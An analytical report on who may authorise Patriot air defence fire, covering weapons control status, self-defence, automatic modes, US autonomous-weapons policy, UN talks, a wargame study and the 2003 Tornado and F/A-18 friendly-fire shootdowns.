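Suppose an aircraft is flying at 300 knots towards an air base that a US Patriot battery defends. It is 40 nautical miles, or about eight minutes, away. It does not respond to IFF, nobody can match it to a flight plan, and it is labelled "unknown". So far it has shown no hostile intent. The mission rules allow the battery to protect the base, but whether the crew may fire at this aircraft depends on both the weapons control status and the form of control.

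| Status | Centralised control | Decentralised control | Cut-off battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | May fire only with permission for this track | May fire unless headquarters forbids it | May fire |
| Weapons tight | May not fire unless the label changes to hostile and headquarters then gives permission | May not fire unless the label changes to hostile | May not fire unless earlier orders let the crew label the track hostile, and it meets the criteria |
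| Weapons hold | May fire only if ordered | May fire only if ordered | May not fire, unless an order given before the link failed covers this case |

The aircraft behaves identically in all nine cases. Under weapons free, the cut-off crew has the most freedom to fire of any crew in the table, although it has the least information because it no longer receives identifications from other units. It has the least freedom under weapons hold, because no new order can reach it.

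If the aircraft releases a fast object that heads for the battery's radar, the crew may fire at the object in all nine cases, because doing so defends the unit. Weapons hold explicitly allows self-defence. For a battery without engagement authority, the exception follows from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's general condition that delegation must respect the inherent right of self-defence. The crew under centralised control doesn't have to wait for the region to answer. It may also fire at the aircraft if the aircraft still threatens the battery.

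Under weapons free and weapons tight, the manual also says that any unit directly threatened by a missile may normally engage it, "friend or foe". The rule includes friendly missiles because a stray one can also kill the crew.

A self-defence claim therefore overrides the whole table, and it may rest on a single classification. If the software mistakes a friendly jet for an incoming missile, neither weapons hold nor centralised control will necessarily protect the pilot. Safeguards that require the crew to ask someone else work only while the crew believes it is not under attack. Only an order like the 2003 one, which stopped Patriot batteries from firing even in self-defence, would remove this exception.

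### How far "self" reaches

The radar, the launchers and the crew's cabin are easy cases, since an attack on any of them is an attack on the unit.

Defending the base is a harder case, because protecting it is usually the battery's mission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish self-defence, in which a unit uses its own weapons against an attack or threat of attack on itself, from point defence, which protects a limited area. One of their examples of point defence is a surface-to-air missile unit placed beside an airfield to guard it. That unit needs engagement authority to fire in defence of the runway, because doing so is its mission, but it can defend itself without that authority.

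The boundary between self-defence and fire that needs permission is unclear because self-defence under US rules includes other US forces "in the vicinity". If a missile is falling on an American barracks next to the battery, the crew can fairly claim self-defence. The claim is weaker if the missile is heading for the far side of a large base, and weaker still if it is heading for an empty warehouse there. Patriot can protect an area much larger than its own position, so under a broad reading of "vicinity" the crew could claim self-defence for nearly everything the battery defends, and engagement authority would mean very little. Under a very narrow reading, the crew would have to wait for permission while a missile fell on soldiers next to the battery.

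The U.S. Air Force's 2025 paper is more cautious. It states that self-defence "may or may not extend to defense of others" and leaves the details to special instructions for the operation. This is hard to reconcile with the standing rules if "others" includes nearby American troops, but it makes more sense if the word refers to allies, civilians and contractors. The paper states that it is not authoritative, so a crew in doubt should follow the standing rules and its local instructions.

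A base may also have its own weapons, under a different commander. In an example in the same paper, the base commander receives authority through the airspace control order (the regular order that sets out who may use which airspace) to use short-range weapons inside a base defence zone, which extends only as far as those weapons can reach. The base's own operations centre directs these weapons, while a Patriot battery protecting the same runway answers to the regional air defence commander. The area air defence commander may also take control of any base weapons that are useful for the wider battle.

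Between 1984 and 1996, U.S. Air Force police at two bases in South Korea operated shoulder-fired Stinger missiles. Many airmen still came to believe that defending air bases was entirely the Army's job, partly because a 1984 agreement, since expired, gave the Army the main responsibility. As small drones become more common, the Air Force now warns commanders not to assume that another service's weapons will be available.

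A battery's self-defence authority covers nearby allied troops only if the President or the Secretary of Defense has extended it to them. The mission's ROE can then name the allied forces that the battery may protect, and the crew doesn't have to ask again during an attack.

When an ally's equipment for identifying aircraft or communicating with headquarters is inadequate, the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest adding control measures or limiting that ally's units to self-defence. A battery limited in this way may have no authority to defend an American camp next door, even if a planner has counted it among the camp's defences.

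### Why missile authority goes down and aircraft authority stays up

In a Joint Chiefs of Staff example of delegation by target type, the battery has authority to engage ballistic missiles, and the smallest short-range units have authority to engage cruise missiles and drones. Authority to engage enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or higher.

The most obvious reason to delegate authority to fire is that a ballistic missile often leaves no time to ask permission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore want that authority held at the lowest practical level. They also recommend that the rules of engagement normally allow immediate fire at ballistic and cruise missiles on detection, because of their distinctive flight profiles and the warheads they might carry. A general can add little in the last minute, except perhaps a warning that the radar data is wrong.

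With an aircraft, a higher headquarters often has information that the battery lacks. It may have the flight plan, be in radio contact with the pilot or know that a damaged fighter is coming home early. An aircraft shot down by mistake may also belong to a country that was not yet at war. Asking headquarters before firing is therefore more likely to be worth the minutes it takes.

This reasoning fits drones badly. Shooting one down by mistake does less harm than shooting down a crewed aircraft, and there may be too many drones for a regional command to consider one at a time. But many small friendly drones have no IFF and look the same or nearly the same as hostile ones. A short-range unit with authority to shoot at drones may be the least able to tell whose they are. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend detailed procedures to keep friendly drones apart from the defences, which would deal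 with identification before takeoff.

There is no agreed general answer on how far to delegate. The U.S. Air Force says commanders should delegate air defence authority to the lowest practical level. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise a control centre to keep engagement authority for as long as it can manage the battle adequately. The two positions are compatible, but both cautious and aggressive commanders could find support in them.

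In Patriot, this division of authority is less secure than it looks, because the same crew engages both missiles and aircraft from the same screens. For example, the battery might have authority to engage ballistic missiles under weapons free, while aircraft are under weapons tight and centralised control. If the software then classifies a friendly jet as a ballistic missile, the battery appears to have authority to fire without identifying the target as hostile or getting the region's permission.

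### Peacetime authority over drones

All these arrangements assume a joint force commander and an air defence plan, but usually neither is in place when a drone flies over an American base in peacetime. Unless the government has activated a war plan or issued a national order, commanders of installations in the continental United States act under the standing rules for the use of force or under federal law, according to the U.S. Air Force. The standing rules for the use of force, a companion to the standing rules of engagement, cover security duties at military installations, among other tasks. A Patriot unit on a national air defence mission still follows the rules of engagement.

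Section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code is the main federal law governing action at military sites against drones that threaten a "covered facility or asset". Guards at two submarine bases, Kings Bay in Georgia and Bangor in Washington state, rely on it. The civil aviation authority has closed the airspace above both bases, so any drone entry is already a violation. The entry alerts the guards, who can then use a planned response or improvise one.

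The annual defence act that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 gave state and local officials legal authority to deal with threatening drones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Counter-Drone Powers Expand After Trump Signs Defense Bill* (2025). It also gave counter-drone powers to tribal governments and the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. Supporters of the act pointed to the 2026 World Cup, and the chair and vice chair of the National Governors Association complained that federal law had "hindered states' ability to take action".

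According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026), state and local police and prison staff need special federal training, and their equipment needs approval from both the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. They may then take the steps necessary to "mitigate a credible threat" to people, facilities, large public events, critical infrastructure or prisons.

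Accounts differ on who does the training. Fox Rothschild names the Department of Homeland Security. Ten days before the signing, Bloomberg Government's *Defense Policy Bill Would Give DHS, DOJ New Anti-Drone Authority* (2025) described a "national schoolhouse" under the attorney general, who heads the Department of Justice. Both departments may be involved, or one account may be wrong.

A "credible threat" to safety or security is a different test from hostile intent. A hobbyist who loses control of a drone above a full stadium intends no harm and is not about to use force, but the drone could still fall on someone. Under the wording Fox Rothschild quotes, a trained police officer could probably act against it, while a soldier relying only on the definition of hostile intent would have a weaker case. "Mitigate" also covers more than shooting the drone down, and jamming it or taking over its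 controls would often be safer above a crowd.

For the armed forces, the act deals more with organisation and the meaning of existing powers. It requires the Pentagon to set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to lead its work against small drones, according to the trade publication DroneLife. The task force's director must identify how the services differ in interpreting section 130i, including what each regards as a "covered facility or asset", and a report to Congress is due within 180 days. If the interpretations differ, an Army commander and an Air Force commander with similar bases could both follow good legal advice and still reach opposite conclusions about the same drone.

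Other NATO countries have their own laws on who may shoot down a drone over their territory, and these American statutes do not decide the matter there. A US battery stationed in Poland, for instance, would have to work within limits set by both governments. Under the joint doctrine, its crew might need approval from the area air defence commander to fire at a drone in friendly airspace, since the United States would not be in an active conflict there. Firing across a border may also require separate authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore favour concluding international agreements on missile defence in advance, because there is no time to negotiate once a missile is in the air.

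## How automatic fire is authorised in advance

People authorise a Patriot battery's automatic fire before a target appears, by choosing what the system may shoot at and when. In automatic mode, nobody gives a separate order to fire at each track.

### Four choices made before the target appears

The most visible choice is whether the system runs in semi-automatic or automatic mode. Another is which classes of threat the mode covers. In 2003, Patriot batteries could operate in an automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, so a crew could presumably let the system fire at those and still approve each shot at an aircraft.

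Classification criteria determine which class the software gives a track, and they are often the first of the four choices to be made. The speeds and flight profiles that mark a track as a ballistic missile are in the software before the battery deploys, and the battery commander may not know exactly what they are.

The last choice is whether to keep launchers ready or on standby, where they cannot fire. After Patriot shot down the British Tornado in 2003, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Hawley thinks they wanted a chance to check before anything fired. This safeguard depended on everyone remembering that the system was still in automatic mode, and soon an order to make launchers ready led the system to fire automatically on a US Navy F/A-18.

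The system fires only when all four conditions are met, so whichever is met last triggers the launch. Suppose a battery switches to automatic mode for ballistic missiles at 18:00 with its launchers on standby. At 03:00 the software classifies a track as a ballistic missile, but the system does not fire because the launchers are still on standby. At 03:01 an officer at battalion orders the launchers to ready as a precaution, and the system fires. The officer has in effect given the order to fire, perhaps without realising it. Different people may also have made the four choices months apart, which makes it hard to establish afterwards who authorised the launch.

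### From Safeguard to the Scuds

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the engagement logic for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built for nuclear war. Safeguard was the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, and the United States deployed it only briefly in the 1970s. Once someone gave it permission to begin, its computer controlled most of the battle.

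Hawley considers automatic fire reasonable for Safeguard, which was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. There would be few innocent objects there, and a mistaken shot would matter much less than a missed warhead. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft and airliners, and has far more chances to misclassify something. The Army included the automatic mode in Patriot because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War situations.

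The mode also has few "decision leverage points", Hawley's term for points where an operator can influence the engagement logic without taking over or stopping it. Keeping launchers on standby in 2003 looks like an attempt to add one from outside the mode.

The Army was divided over automatic mode even before Patriot reached units. Some officers already wanted it to be the preferred mode, which may explain why the 1984 guidance and the 1987 manual disagreed.

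The 1991 Gulf War strengthened the case for automatic fire. Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds, crude ballistic missiles, because semi-automatic mode gave too little computer support for such short engagements. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that problems with classification and identification caused near misses with friendly aircraft, but no friendly aircraft was lost. He believes the apparent success led to complacency. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning air defence officials about automatic operation, but they did not change their approach.

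The war was weak evidence for trusting the mode more widely. Critics have long disputed how many Scuds Patriot actually hit, and even if the mode works against Scuds, that does not show it can distinguish a Scud from a jet. Hawley still thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles requires automatic fire, because operators who insisted on controlling each shot could be overwhelmed.

### Two naval systems

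The US Navy's Aegis and Phalanx systems show other ways to authorise fire in advance. Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radars mounted on it. It defends against missiles that have got past a ship's other weapons, and its range is only about a mile. In automatic mode it searches, evaluates, tracks and fires by itself. According to public descriptions, it checks whether an object is approaching, whether it could still hit the ship and whether its speed is within set limits, but it does not check IFF. A captain who enables automatic mode therefore accepts that Phalanx may fire at a friendly aircraft that behaves like a missile. This risk exists only very close to the ship, and the captain can warn friendly pilots to stay away.

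Aegis can fire much farther, so it needs more specific conditions for automatic fire. Its crew can enter "doctrine statements", which are rules in the software, not an army's firing doctrine. Each statement describes a kind of track by features such as speed, height, distance and direction, and sets the system's response. In the most automatic setting, the ship fires at any matching track unless somebody stops it. A captain can allow automatic fire at low, fast objects from one direction and keep fire at everything else under manual control.

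Phalanx limits the damage from a bad classification mainly through its short range, while Aegis does so mainly by letting the crew narrow the conditions for automatic fire. Patriot has a long range and, in Hawley's account, few ways to adjust the automatic mode once it is on. Its advance permission therefore relies more heavily on the classification criteria being right.

### Writing the rules as software

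Some designers have proposed putting the ROE into the machine. *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System* (Sanders, 2009), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, sets out such a design. Sanders, a US Navy lieutenant commander, argued that missile defence leaves people time only to override the computer. He did not build or test the system.

The central component is an "ROE unit" with two parts. One stores and applies the rules, and the other stores facts about sensors, weapons and chains of command. When a sensor reports a launch, the unit checks the data against the rules and facts and returns "Shoot", "Don't Shoot" or "Wait". Another component passes the result to the weapon. An operator watches the process on a screen and can change the rules without rewriting the program.

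Sanders derived ten sample policies from four imagined attacks and false alarms. Among other things, the unit may shoot if:

- three sources report the missile, or two do and an authorised operator accepts the shortage
- the interception would happen inside a preset area, and far enough from the airspace of uninvolved countries (300 miles in his example)
- the calculated chance of success is at least 80 per cent
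- the object's speed and flight pattern are normal for the weapon identified
- somebody has refreshed the stored facts within ten days, or within one or two in a fast-moving campaign
- no higher leader has overridden the system

Most of Sanders's ten sample policies set conditions that a computer can check. They include safeguards that a simple automatic mode may lack, such as a limit on how old the information can be. But Sanders does not say whether all ten must be satisfied or which takes priority if they conflict. None of them produces the answer "Wait". He writes that ROE must always recognise the right of self-defence, but none of the sample policies mentions it.

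The translation into code is imperfect even in his own example. One policy allows fire at a moving object "identified as a threat" once its position, time, speed and weapon type are known. The version he prepared for the computer lists position, time, speed and type but omits the requirement that the object be identified as a threat. Taken alone, that rule would order fire at any tracked object of a known type, including a friendly one. Another rule might prevent this, but a lawyer who approved the English text would not have approved the rule the machine executes.

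Sanders also repeats the objections that the computer scientist David Parnas raised in 1985 to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a missile shield. Parnas argued that a battle would be too short for people to intervene, which supports automation. He also argued that developers could neither test the software under realistic conditions nor predict its behaviour, because nobody would know the mix of weapons and sensors until the battle began. These last two points count against trusting the automation, and Sanders leaves testing to future work.

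A more recent proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea to AI systems generally. It would register each system to a legally responsible person and attach terms that a computer evaluates whenever the system acts, using the law in force at that moment. Authority could also be revoked. The paper's definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons, but it lists defence use among the limits of the design, and empirical validation is still an open question. For air defence, the most useful part is the link to a named person, which Patriot's four separate choices can obscure.

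### Can automatic fire be self-defence?

Under the SROE, self-defence depends on a judgement about hostile act or hostile intent. That creates a problem for a system that fires without anyone judging the target. The argument runs as follows:

1. Self-defence requires a judgement based on all the facts known at the time.
2. Automatic mode makes no such judgement when it fires.
3. Automatic fire is therefore self-defence only if the commander's earlier decision to enable the mode counts as the judgement.

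A commander may authorise automatic fire under the mission rules as well as under self-defence authority. For example, the ROE may permit immediate engagement of ballistic missiles on detection. But self-defence is the permission that still applies under weapons hold and when communications are lost, so it matters whether an automatic mode can rely on it.

A missile descending on a battery is plainly a hostile act, but a person or system must still classify the object as a missile. Self-defence therefore requires little judgement when that classification is nearly certain, and much more for an aircraft.

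Automatic mode may involve some judgement. The 1987 Patriot software rescored tracks every few seconds and usually sent a last IFF query before launch, so some of its information was more recent than a person's. But it could use only data it received in a form it could process. If a neighbouring unit telephoned to report a friendly jet with a broken transponder, US forces would have important information missing from the score.

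If an operator examines the track and decides to let the countdown run, a person has judged the target, and the second premise is false for that launch. But the countdown would also have run if the operator had been looking elsewhere, so supervision shows only that someone could have judged the target.

A defender of automatic mode can reply that the commander's earlier decision to enable it under stated conditions is itself the judgement. The commander has decided that any object of a certain type, on a certain path towards a certain place, is an attack. Officers routinely make conditional decisions, for instance when they tell a sentry to return fire if anyone shoots. The US delegation took a similar view in the UN talks. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a statement in which the delegation argued that an operator who reflexively approves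 every recommended strike exercises little judgement, whereas judgement "can be implemented through the use of automation".

The reply is convincing when hardly any innocent object could meet the conditions for firing. For example, a captain who lets a short-range gun fire at fast objects about to hit the ship has probably considered nearly every fact that will matter. But the reply is weak if the conditions also describe a damaged fighter hurrying to land, because the commander then has not judged that everything meeting them is an attack.

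Conditions can also change while automatic fire stays enabled. Suppose a commander enables it at 06:00 after a warning of a missile salvo. By 09:00 the threat has passed, and another unit's radar has started causing false tracks. The decision was sound at 06:00, but self-defence depends on the facts known when force is used.

If the commander learns of the change and leaves the mode on, that is a new decision, which others can judge on the new facts. The case is harder if the battalion knows about the interference but the battery does not, because those who know may be unable to switch the mode off. An authorisation needs an expiry time, a list of events that cancel it and someone responsible for reporting them. Sanders's ten-day limit on old data is a crude version of this.

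Enabling the automatic mode can arguably count as the required judgement, but only for narrow conditions and while somebody keeps checking that they still hold. A commander could avoid the legal problem by relying on mission rules instead, which would settle who had permission to fire but would not reduce the danger to a misclassified friendly aircraft.

### The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons

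According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the main American policy on such systems is Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 by Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence. It defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time. Patriot in automatic mode fits this definition, although its software long predates the policy.

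The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each shot. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on trust in the machine's performance. They find that the 2012 text mainly concerns design, through testing, verification and training. It does provide for direct control in one situation, when a weapon cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended. The weapon should then prompt for human input or stop. By contrast, when its IFF equipment failed, the 1987 Patriot software skipped the last query and launched.

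The current text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on development.

Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Both the 2012 and 2023 versions exempt supervised systems that provide local defence of crewed bases, ships or vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks. A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defenders can handle individually. The 2012 exemption did not cover systems that select people as targets. The 2023 version limits the exemption to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, and extends it to supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

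The exemption covers the situations in which waiting for a person is most dangerous, and Hawley's view of large missile salvos supports it. But its limits are not entirely clear. An aircraft is equipment even with a pilot inside, so the word "materiel" does not obviously restrict automatic fire to missiles. The word "local" suits Phalanx better than the longer-ranged Patriot. The exemption removes only a review of the weapon. Whoever authorises the weapon's use must still follow the ROE, so an exempt system has no standing permission to fire.

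Supervision can also mean very little in practice. According to Hawley, systems such as Patriot operated for about twenty years before 2017 under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. Officials could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". A commander could claim to meet the similar requirement for "appropriate" judgement just as easily, unless the orders specify what the supervisor must check.

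A weapon's classification may also depend on the orders governing its use. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. A change of orders could then remove the human decision without changing the weapon itself.

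The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security described the update as still pending on 24 July, and the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risk that a hurried revision would compress testing or curtail human judgement. Among other questions, he asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire by autonomous systems.

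Congress may put part of the policy into law. The Senate's draft of the annual defence act would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026). It would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it does not define.

### The UN talks

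No treaty yet sets separate rules for automatic air defence. States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, an expert group submitted a final report with "elements for an instrument" that could serve as a basis for negotiation. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

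The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. More than 100 states wanted one, but decisions require consensus. Russia obstructed stricter limits and the United States did not support binding rules, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The participants agreed to continue work on a possible instrument until 2028 but did not commit to making it binding.

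Human Rights Watch defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor data instead of human input. Patriot and Phalanx in automatic mode would meet that definition, even though they only defend. A future protocol would have to regulate or exempt them, and an exemption would raise the same questions as the Pentagon's "local defence". For now, the outcome in Geneva leaves each state's existing obligations, policy and ROE in place.

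### How experts chose in a wargame

A wargame gives some evidence of how people make this choice before they know the target. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academic research, and divided them into 48 teams. The players acted as senior officials advising the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis, in which Chinese militia boats were manoeuvring dangerously close to an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near Taiwan. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

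The fleet had a new AI system that linked the ships' defences and could run with or without human approval of each shot. According to the briefing, full autonomy improved combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 per cent. Teams could recommend that the AI fire automatically, that it choose targets while a person fired, or that people do both. They could also recommend several kinds of order to hold fire, and select more than one option.

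The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some teams read that the system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time in tests, others 95 to 99 per cent. Some read that the crew had only basic training on the system, others that the crew was well trained. Neither fact had a statistically significant effect on what the teams recommended.

This finding casts some doubt on the idea that enabling a mode expresses a considered judgement. A commander weighing the known facts should care about the difference between 70 per cent accuracy, where the system misjudges three threats in ten, and 99 per cent, where it misjudges one in a hundred. But the study had only 48 teams, about twelve for each of four combinations, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The targets were also crewed boats whose intentions were unclear, and the players were advising a president rather than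 running a ship. People might pay more attention to accuracy if they had to set the mode themselves against incoming missiles.

In the second round, the president had used the system regardless of the team's advice. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer in the network fired on militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. The teams then had to plan a response, and whether China was trying to escalate did affect their choices. The scenario illustrates the problem of changing conditions, since the approval came days before the fatal incident.

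Lamparth and colleagues also had three language models simulate the teams. GPT-3.5 chose full automatic fire more often than GPT-4 and GPT-4o did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o tended more than the human teams to let the AI select targets while a person fired. Telling the models that the players were all pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their results are now mainly of historical interest.

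## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the three men aboard. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot radar.

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. They had no orders to fight aircraft. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of weapons testing, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, when almost anything flying over Iraq had to be American or British. If the batteries couldn't tell a missile from an aeroplane, he said, they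 needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". Both crews thought they were firing at missiles, so a tighter rule on aircraft would have stopped neither of them. Any useful restriction had to cover missiles too, including those that seemed to be aimed at the battery.

### A Tornado on its way home

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, Tornado ZG710 was returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Many accounts give the date as 22 March because it was still the 22nd in Britain. The aircraft was the second of a pair in a larger coalition group. Its crew had completed the checks for re-entering Kuwaiti airspace, including a look at the IFF switches, and was following the published speeds and heights for the return. The pilot had just begun his descent.

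A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen showed one apparently heading straight for the battery. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence. The interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both airmen instantly.

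This account comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a public summary of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The crew believed that a missile was about to hit their own position and had little time to decide. The board thought they had about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The board and Hawley may have started counting at different moments, but neither explains how they reached their figure.

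The board named eight contributory factors. Five concerned the battery: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's IFF, the routing of aircraft, and the instructions given to aircrew.

The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles were "not robust enough" to prevent the crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had classified as one of these missiles. Although rules of engagement can't change how software classifies a track, they can require more than a classification before a crew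 fires. The summary doesn't explain what a more robust rule would have required.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, which had proper voice and data links. The Ministry of Defence describes the battery as operating autonomously, although it had this radio contact. The crew lacked a wider picture of other aircraft in the area.

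IFF failed on both the Patriot battery and the Tornado. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries throughout the engagement, but it had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that every coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board suspected that the poor communications had made the codes harder to obtain. Ground staff had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had reported no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a type of power failure that might not show in the cockpit.

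If that failure disabled every mode, Mode 1 codes at the battery would have made no difference on this flight. The board still counted the lack of codes as a factor because it made an accident more likely.

Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with another Patriot unit, recalls in *Blue On Blue* that the first news to reach that unit blamed the Tornado's dead crew. Press reports later claimed that the airmen had failed to turn on their IFF. The board rejected this and concluded that the navigator had not switched it off, either deliberately or by accident.

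The American and British investigations both published their conclusions on 14 May 2004. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement. It found no negligence and disciplined nobody. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, likewise told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules when it misidentified the jet.

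The American statement attributes the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board accepts that this failure contributed, but also criticises the software criteria, the rules of engagement and the training. The board's view is more convincing, because transponders were bound to fail on some of the thousands of flights over Iraq, and a defence that treats a friendly jet without a working transponder as an incoming missile will eventually shoot one down.

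### What might have saved the Tornado

A Mode 4 reply was the only remedy the board was certain would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The British commander who reviewed the findings wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off and the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every type of failure. Either measure might have alerted the crew in time to use the special procedures for aircraft without IFF, although the board found the instructions for such flights misleading.

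Narrower criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, might have prevented the mistake before the Patriot crew saw anything. They would have matched fewer flight profiles, but the actual criteria are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether a narrower set would have excluded a descending Tornado. Narrower criteria would also have increased the chance of missing a missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

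Waiting would probably have worked too, because the board thought the system would have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. Waiting is also hard for a crew that thinks it is the target. The crew could perhaps have switched off its radar so that the supposed missile had no signal to follow, but that would have left the ground troops it was protecting without cover against ballistic missiles.

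The case for better communications is a little weaker. The board judged that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been "more likely" to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF, but someone would still have had to notice the track, match it to a returning Tornado and tell the crew within a minute.

A stricter weapons control status would not have protected the aircraft, because the crew fired in self-defence. A rule requiring a second source before firing at an anti-radiation missile might have protected it, if the relay was quick enough. Only removing the battery's right to fire in self-defence without permission was certain to prevent the launch. Without any new rule, planners could also have written return procedures that allowed for the Patriot batteries' positions and missile range. The board noted that the Tornado might then have taken a different route.

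### The F/A-18 and the second look

After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby to give commanders what Hawley calls a "second look". The measure failed after about ten days.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when they passed near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the conclusions of Central Command's investigators. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command post, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front reported a missile too, and judged that it was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. Each report made the other units more confident. The command post then ordered the launch of two missiles,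 and White was killed.

Hawley gives a different account of the last step. The tactical director at the command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. Central Command may have been describing the effect of the same order, in which case the accounts differ only about what the director intended. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, also reports an order to bring up the launchers, but he had left the battalion before the shootdown and relies on unnamed sources for what happened that night.

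A larger disagreement concerns what the radars had detected. Central Command said all three sites mistook the F/A-18 for a missile, and Hawley gave the same account in 2007. By 2017 he was saying instead that electromagnetic interference had created a false track where there was no missile. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that uses its own seeker as it approaches the target. In this account, the seeker had no missile to find and picked up White's aircraft nearby. Riggs's sources mention a second, "unknown" target on the command post's screen besides the missile track. If that was White's jet, it supports Hawley's later explanation.

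In either version, the agreement between the sites was weaker evidence than it seemed. Independent errors are unlikely to match, but these sites used the same kind of radar and software and shared their detections with each other.

They also had reasons for doubt. Before the invasion, Riggs and his colleagues were in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait when a ballistic missile symbol appeared. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks, but the units supporting the US Marines in Kuwait did not hear about it. The US Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal paper from that September, confirms that Patriot sites in different countries did not share information about such anomalies. It also describes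 crews' general knowledge of Patriot's preset data, and of how those data affected the battle, as "minimal".

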